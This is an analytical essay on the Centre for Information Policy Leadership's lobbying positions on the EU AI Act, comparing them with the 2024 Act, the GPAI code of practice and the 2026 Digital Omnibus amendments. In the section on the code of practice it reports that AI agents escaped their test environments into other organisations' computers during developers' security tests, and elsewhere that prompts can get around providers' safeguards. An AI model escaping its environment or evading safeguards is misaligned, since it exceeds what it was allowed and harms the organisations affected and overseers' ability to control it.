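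Two other examples in CIPL's paper fit its argument better. A self-driving vehicle is less likely to hurt someone in a mine than in a residential street, although the use is nominally the same. And classifying every system that draws inferences from biometric data as high-risk, roughly as Parliament had proposed, would include the face filters people use in video calls. Both examples show that a list can be too coarse, though more precise wording would solve the second problem without letting each company argue its own case.

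In 2021, CIPL had wanted the deployer of a GPAI system to bear primary responsibility for compliance. It now wanted liability to fall chiefly on "the party most closely associated with generating the harm". This could be a developer who had tested a system too little or misled customers about its capabilities, or a user who ignored the developer's warnings. Contracts would allocate much of the remaining liability. If a developer's contract prohibited a high-risk use, a customer who deliberately broke that term should bear the risk of misuse.

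That is fair when the customer's misuse causes the harm, but less helpful when a defect in the model does, because a small customer can rarely negotiate terms with a large developer, and a rejected job applicant is not a party to the contract. Liability rules also determine who pays after the damage, whereas most of the AI Act concerns what companies must do beforehand.

CIPL again saw no need for a new AI regulator in most circumstances, because it expected one to overlap with existing authorities and create legal uncertainty. Its model for coordinating those authorities was the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which several regulators share staff, projects and guidance.

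CIPL also dropped its narrow 2021 definition of AI. An endnote in the *Ten Recommendations* adopted a much broader one from the US standards agency NIST, which had adapted it from the OECD. The new definition covers machine-based systems that generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, with varying levels of autonomy, whether or not they learn or adapt. CIPL did not explain the change, but it may have wanted a definition that many countries already recognised. Parliament had also taken its definition from the OECD, and business groups such as the Polish Confederation Lewiatan, in *EU AI Act* (2023), were asking the negotiators to do the same.

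### The case for duties on model developers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London and Brussels, addressed the negotiators directly in its briefing *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023). The briefing opposed CIPL's positions on nearly every disputed point.

The institute argued that a foundation model's risks cannot all be left to the companies that use it, because an error in the model can spread to every product built on it and those companies often lack the money, access and expertise to correct it. The institute therefore objected to Article 4c of the Council's version, which seemed to let a developer escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. CIPL's proposal on contracts is narrower, since it concerns customers who knowingly break the terms, but a developer could exploit it in a similar way by prohibiting every high-risk use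 in the contract and not testing the model for any of them.

The journal article *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* adds two reasons to look at the model itself, both of them problems that do not depend on a particular customer's purpose. Users can word their prompts to get around a provider's safeguards, and a study of 14 language models suggests that many popular ones have a built-in political bias.

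The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to keep Parliament's Article 28b and add substantially to it. Developers would notify the authorities when they began a large training run, and disclose the computing power used and the results of capability tests. An outside body would assess each foundation model before it went on the market, and the developer would have to prove that the model was safe. The developer would then release it in stages, with limits on use and modification. Open-source models would receive no general exemption, though a new EU AI Office could exempt some that served the public.

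The institute compared foundation models to the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States. The comparison works for new and powerful models whose behaviour is hard to predict, but it makes less sense for small ones. In the appliedAI survey, 45% of the start-ups considered their system general-purpose. Many had probably only adapted someone else's model, but requiring outside approval of every foundation model would still have heavily burdened some small developers.

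The evidence for outside assessment is also less one-sided than the briefing implies. The institute wrote that company self-assessments and audits under contract have "consistently been proven" to be of lower quality than accredited third-party or governmental audits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, one of the studies it cited, found that private garages passed more cars in emissions tests when they had more competitors nearby, which shows that inspectors may be lenient towards customers who can go elsewhere. But manufacturers in the EU also choose and pay the certification bodies that the institute wanted to use.

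The institute also opposed the new filters for high-risk systems because it feared the Act would lose its effect if companies could decide for themselves that their systems were harmless. If there had to be exceptions, it wanted the AI Office or the Commission to remove particular uses from the high-risk list once there was evidence that they were safe. This would address CIPL's concern that the list was too broad, without relying on companies to judge their own products.

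### What the 2024 Act adopted

The table compares CIPL's main requests with the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as adopted and before the amendments of 2026.

| Issue | CIPL's request | The 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI (Art. 3) | 2021: only systems that learn, adapt and make human-like decisions, with processes that humans define excluded. 2023: a broad definition derived from the OECD's | A broad definition close to the OECD's. Systems "may" adapt but need not. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people |
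| Exemption from high-risk status (Art. 6(3)) | Rebuttable presumptions | The provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, but never one that profiles people |
| Task allocation at work (Annex III) | A narrower entry | High-risk only if the system allocates tasks based on behaviour or personal traits |
| Adding high-risk uses (Art. 7) | Only final decisions by courts or authorities as evidence of harm | Reports and documented allegations still count |
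| Data quality (Art. 10) | Remove the requirement, or soften it to best efforts or industry standards | Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete |
| Open source (Arts. 2 and 53) | Duties for whoever controls the purpose and use | Open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules. Open-source models have fewer duties unless they pose systemic risk |
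| Biometric verification (Annex III) | Outside the Act | Outside the high-risk category for biometric identification, but not outside the Act |
| Serious incidents (Arts. 3 and 73) | A narrower duty to report malfunctions, and no duplicate reports | No duty to report near misses, but indirect harm and breaches of fundamental rights law count. Some providers with equivalent duties under other laws report less |
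| Value chain (Art. 25) | Primary responsibility for the deployer of GPAI | A company that turns a general system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. The original provider must usually help |
| GPAI models (Arts. 51–56) | Judge the use, not the model | Duties for all model providers, with more for models that pose systemic risk |

The Act partly met CIPL's requests on most of these points, but seldom in the form CIPL had proposed. The exemption from high-risk status comes closest to its central idea. A provider can use the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or only prepares for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might therefore be exempt, even though recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses.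 Software that ranks applicants would not be, because it evaluates their personal characteristics, which counts as profiling.

The exemption also has a safeguard that CIPL's scheme of March 2021 lacked. Under Article 6(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider who considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document that assessment before launching the system, and must also register. Authorities can ask to see the assessment. A provider's mistake might still go unnoticed for years, but there would be a record of the decision.

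The exemption applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it probably does not cover CIPL's best-known example, software that sorts retinal images by urgency. That software is probably a medical device that needs an outside safety check, which would make it high-risk under the Act's separate rule for regulated products, even if a doctor reviewed every image.

The European Union also narrowed the biometric rules in the recitals. Recital 15 excludes verification used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as when unlocking a phone. Recital 16 excludes some minor features from biometric categorisation, such as a filter that shows shoppers a product on their own face. The exclusion in Recital 16 resembles CIPL's point about video calls. A less attractive consequence of Recital 12 is that a recruiter's handwritten scoring formula would fall outside the Act.

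The legislators rejected CIPL's view of GPAI. Under Article 53, every provider of a GPAI model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Unless the model is open-source, the provider must also keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on it. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against attacks and report serious incidents. Codes of practice spell out how providers can comply.

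The compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk, the device that CIPL had recommended for high-risk uses. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Act specifies that the Commission judges the rebuttal. The Commission's new AI Office supervises GPAI models, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems. The Act therefore only partly followed CIPL's advice against a new regulator.

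The Act did not adopt the Ada Lovelace Institute's position either. It requires no outside approval before a model's release and no staged release, and it exempts open-source models from some duties. Article 25 also keeps a version of the disclaimer, under which an original provider that clearly rules out high-risk uses need not give documentation to a company that adapts the system for one. But the disclaimer does not remove the duties under Article 53, so the developer of the underlying model cannot use it to avoid all responsibility.

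None of this shows that CIPL caused the changes it wanted. Other organisations addressed the trilogues directly. The Polish Confederation Lewiatan asked for a narrower high-risk category, especially in employment, and for duties to be divided differently between developers and deployers. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a position paper from a technology trade association, urged the negotiators to keep the Act risk-based. In November 2023, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by several industry associations, criticised the GPAI proposals on similar grounds.

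CIPL's broader complaint has some academic support. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers agrees that regulation should follow risk but argues that important provisions of the Act do not. The compute threshold is a likely example, because it measures the computation used to train a model and does not directly measure harm. However, a regulator can check it more easily than a prediction about harm, and can apply it before anyone has used the model.

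Ebers thinks the Act contains enough tools to fix the problem. For example, the Commission can issue guidelines on classification, add or remove high-risk uses, and change the threshold. Smuha and Yeung would worry more about who carries out the assessments. The exemption in Article 6(3) illustrates both concerns, because it brings the law closer to each system's actual risk but leaves the first judgment to the company that sells the system.

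## CIPL's work on implementation and the 2026 amendments

When the AI Act came into force in August 2024, companies still lacked much of the detail they needed to follow it. The EU had not yet produced a code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), technical standards, or guidelines on high-risk systems. CIPL commented on the code, then ran a series of meetings on how to comply. In 2026, before the high-risk rules had started to apply, it joined the debate on amending the Act.

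### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Commission's AI Office began work on the code with a questionnaire about the risks of GPAI models and possible safeguards. CIPL's *Response to the European AI Office’s Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024), submitted on 18 September, asked for a code that was "not prescriptive". Companies would assess the risks of each model or product, and the practices they had to follow would depend on the result.

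The AI Office asked respondents to rate dozens of measures on a scale from "strongly agree" to "disagree". CIPL left the ratings blank, explaining that it did not know how to interpret options such as "somewhat agree" and that a single answer could not allow for differences between models and uses. The objection has some merit, since controlling who has access works for a model that a company runs on its own servers but not for one that anyone can download. But the blank ratings leave it unclear what CIPL thought of the more demanding measures, such as whistleblower protections or third-party audits. In its comments, CIPL mentioned only a "potential role" for voluntary outside assessments and said that whether to require outside checks depends on the context.

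The comments did call for providers to manage their data well, design models to be trustworthy from the start, measure performance regularly and put guardrails on deployed products. CIPL also supported techniques that make a model "unlearn" harmful capabilities. Where feasible, it wanted providers to document their evaluations, report publicly on how they evaluate, and have an ethics council oversee the work. It also wanted the code to set minimum technical standards for every provider, however small, particularly if larger organisations would build the model into their own products. Such standards would protect the companies that buy models, but they are hard to reconcile with a code that is not prescriptive.

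The AI Office's list of systemic risks ranged from specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, to effects on "the society as a whole". CIPL objected to the broadest categories and asked for the list to focus on actual harms, giving harassment and extremism as examples. The objection is reasonable, because a provider can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack but not whether it harms society in general. The examples are less convincing, since the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to the most capable models, and much weaker ones can write abusive messages. The code, published in July 2025, kept the broad categories but also required providers of these models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

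The code's approach to internal governance is close to CIPL's idea of accountability. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies can choose how to organise this, as CIPL wanted. But the study, published more than a year after the code, focused on this measure because it most needed clarification, and included a detailed checklist. When a rule leaves the method open, companies may soon ask for more detail than the legislators provided.

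CIPL also argued that GPAI models cannot act on their surroundings unless someone designs them to do so and builds them into a system, so some risks might mainly concern the deployer. The technical point is correct, but the developer often builds the system too. In 2026, AI agents got out of their environments and into other organisations' computers during developers' own security tests, with no customer involved. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited such cases when she praised the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and the Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Rules that start with the customer's use would come too late for incidents like these.

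### The implementation project

In January 2025, CIPL began a programme of events on complying with the Act. CIPL describes its *EU AI Act Implementation Project* as a two-year initiative that offers practical help but also aims at "influencing future guidance, standards, and interpretations" of the Act. The programme for 2025 included public-policy forums on overlaps with data protection law, risk assessment and company governance. Smaller meetings between the forums covered AI literacy, transparency, the GPAI code, risk assessments and regulatory sandboxes, and most were for project participants and CIPL members. CIPL wrote that it wanted to bring together regulators, companies, academics and civil society.

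The project's first paper, from May 2025, was about AI literacy. Article 4, which had applied since February, required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. CIPL held a roundtable that month on what the article required, how to monitor progress and who might be liable. The paper offered best practices that organisations could adapt, according to CIPL's *Implementing the EU AI Act*.

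The EU has since softened the duty. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. The change should ease the liability concerns, but it also gives companies less reason to check whether their training works.

The June 2025 forum was about the conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR. CIPL (2025) reported that the industry experts, regulators and policymakers who attended accepted that the GDPR "is not the sole answer for regulating AI". They saw particular difficulty with bias testing and with data minimisation, the GDPR's principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need.

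Regulators at the forum recommended combining the GDPR's data protection impact assessment with the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that the AI Act requires from some deployers of high-risk systems. The amended Act partly combines the two. A deployer must still assess fundamental rights, but can refer to or copy the relevant sections of its data protection assessment. CIPL had asked for a similar change in 2021, but for providers' risk management rather than for deployers.

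### The Digital Omnibus and its critics

The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, on 19 November 2025. The main problem was that the standards meant to show companies how to comply and the national authorities meant to supervise them were both late.

Two civil society organisations had objected a month earlier, when the Commission asked for evidence on its plans. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the exercise deregulation in its *Consultation response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* (2025). It complained that the Commission had consulted almost exclusively with industry in its "reality checks", and argued that the problem with the EU's digital laws was weak enforcement and too few resources, not excessive demands.

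In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), Liberties, which represents 21 national civil liberties groups, opposed any delay to the Act's safeguards because companies could meanwhile bring many systems to market without them. It feared that wider exemptions from high-risk status would let tools that rank or score people escape oversight. It also argued that a data protection assessment could not replace a fundamental rights assessment, since the two differ in form and scope.

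Liberties added that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards and should not benefit from the delay. Its evidence for industry's responsibility was weaker. It cited reports by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on industry's influence over the standards and the GPAI code, but influence over the content does not show who caused the delay. The governments were also late in setting up their authorities.

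CIPL held a workshop on the proposal and published the results on 5 March 2026 as *Recommendations on the Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The seven recommendations "reflect considerations emerging from the roundtable", so they are not simply CIPL's own positions. CIPL described the participants only as organisations and technical experts, so it is impossible to tell how widely they shared each view. The European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

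### Agents and bans

Workshop participants opposed a separate legal category for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. According to CIPL, the Act's definition of AI already covers them, because a system that acts must also make decisions. A new category would force developers to work out whether a product was a model, an agent, a system or all three, and might be out of date within a few years.

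The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that show which technologies an outside assessment body is qualified to check, and it does not create a separate category for agents. The workshop was probably right about the definition, but neither the existing definition nor a new one would settle whether the high-risk rules fit agents. Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, and a general office assistant might both book travel and compare job applicants.

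Workshop participants also wanted the Act's bans to be narrow. Parliament and Council were considering a ban on "nudification" apps, which create intimate images of real people without their consent. According to CIPL, the participants agreed that the problem needed an effective response but thought that criminal law and the EU's rules for online platforms were better suited to it. They feared that a broad ban would cover ordinary image-editing software, and wanted to distinguish general tools from systems "deliberately designed or marketed" for abuse.

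The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, goes further. The European Parliament and Council prohibited systems intended to create such images or child sexual abuse material. They also prohibited placing a general system on the market if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

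The second prohibition matters because a popular image generator can cause more harm than a specialised app, even if its provider never advertised the feature. Criminal law can punish the person who makes an image, but the provider is better able to prevent thousands of images. To address the worry about ordinary tools, the legislators limited the ban on intimate images to realistic depictions of identifiable people. It does not apply if the person explicitly consents or if an edit leaves the image no more revealing. Users break the law only if they set out to create the prohibited material.

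### Dates and registration

One option under debate was to let the high-risk rules start once standards were available. CIPL reported that the participants rejected this "moving target" because companies need calendar dates to plan budgets and engineering work. They also wanted at least 12 months between the final standards and the start of the rules, and most thought six months was unrealistic for complex systems.

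These two requests conflict if the standards are late, because a fixed date then leaves companies less than 12 months. The legislators chose fixed dates and did not guarantee the 12 months. The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. To give companies 12 months for Annex III, the standards would have had to be final by 2 December 2026. The Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is not due until September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start.

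The delay will also have effects after 2027. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explained that if one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The 2024 Act already had an exception for existing systems, but the delay extends it to products launched during the additional 16 months. This supports Liberties' objection to the delay, which the legislators did not accept.

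The workshop participants had less success on registration. They supported the Commission's proposal to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they consider exempt from high-risk status. CIPL reported that the participants thought authorities would struggle to review so many entries, and that an entry does not prove that a company manages its risks well. They preferred standard self-assessment templates and, as CIPL had done, compared registration to the notifications that the GDPR had abolished.

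A register can be useful even if nobody reads every entry. If several applicants complain about the same hiring software, an authority can look it up, see that the provider claimed an exemption and ask for the assessment. Without the register, the authority might not know that the assessment existed. The legislators kept the duty to register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and only shortened the form. Providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or summarise why they consider it exempt. Dropping the summary is a real loss, because it would have let outsiders judge the provider's reasoning.

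### Bias testing, sandboxes and supervision

The amendment largely meets CIPL's 2021 request to allow the use of sensitive data to detect bias in all AI systems. The new Article 4a extends this permission, previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, to deployers and to other systems and models, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards.

Workshop participants welcomed the extension but objected to one safeguard, which requires companies to delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. CIPL explained that a model's performance can change after an update or when its users change, so a company may need the data again to check that the correction still works. The participants wanted companies to be allowed to keep the data for as long as strictly necessary for monitoring.

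The argument about repeated testing was reasonable, although stored data on people's health or ethnicity is a tempting target for thieves. A company could collect new data for each test, but that costs more and might make the results hard to compare. The legislators kept the 2024 Act's deletion rule.

The participants also said that many companies hold no such data, and asked for lawful access to data sets from other organisations. The amendment offers little help, and may make sharing harder because one of its conditions is that other parties must not receive or access the sensitive data.

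Workshop participants wanted every member state to recognise the results of regulatory sandbox tests carried out in any other. They also wanted the report that a company receives at the end of a test to be "fully recognised" when the company later has to show that its system meets the Act's requirements. The legislators kept the existing rule, which requires authorities and assessment bodies to take these reports positively into account and use them to speed up the procedure to a reasonable extent. Keeping this rule seems sensible, since a company may change its system after the test. The amendment lets the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, and gives member states until August 2027 to open their own.

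The participants also thought that data protection authorities should join a sandbox only when a project raised difficult GDPR questions. The European Parliament and Council instead required the authorities to take part whenever a system in the sandbox processes personal data, though only in that aspect of the project.

The workshop's last request was for coordination like the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which one authority takes the lead in cross-border cases. The amendment achieves this for some large companies by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a provider builds on its own GPAI model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. CIPL had warned that centralisation would create bottlenecks if the AI Office lacked staff. This is one of the few points on which the workshop and EDRi agreed. Under the amended Act, the AI Office is to receive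 "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure.

The legislators also dealt with two of CIPL's 2021 complaints, about radio equipment and the definition of "safety component", that do not appear in the March report. A product that needs an outside check only because of radio interference, with no effect on health or safety, no longer triggers high-risk status. Functions that only assist users or improve performance do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger someone.

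By contrast, the new Article 25 moves further from CIPL's view that the deployer should bear the main responsibility. It specifies what the original provider must give a company that turns the provider's system into a high-risk one: technical documentation, information on known limitations and access for testing. Providers can now be fined for withholding this help, although they can still disclaim the duty by ruling out high-risk uses.

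### The draft guidelines on high-risk systems

The amendment did not widen the exemption from high-risk status, although Liberties had feared it would. How many systems qualify for the exemption will depend partly on the Commission's guidelines. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released a draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline.

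The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems cover the conditions for the exemption, the exception for systems that profile people, and the role of human involvement, with examples for each area of Annex III, according to CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines*. They also deal with agents under the general classification criteria, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes. This is broadly what participants in CIPL's workshop had wanted.

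The consultation ran until 23 June. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent decisions, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. CIPL does not seem to have published a response, although it had been asking for official examples of high-risk uses since 2021.
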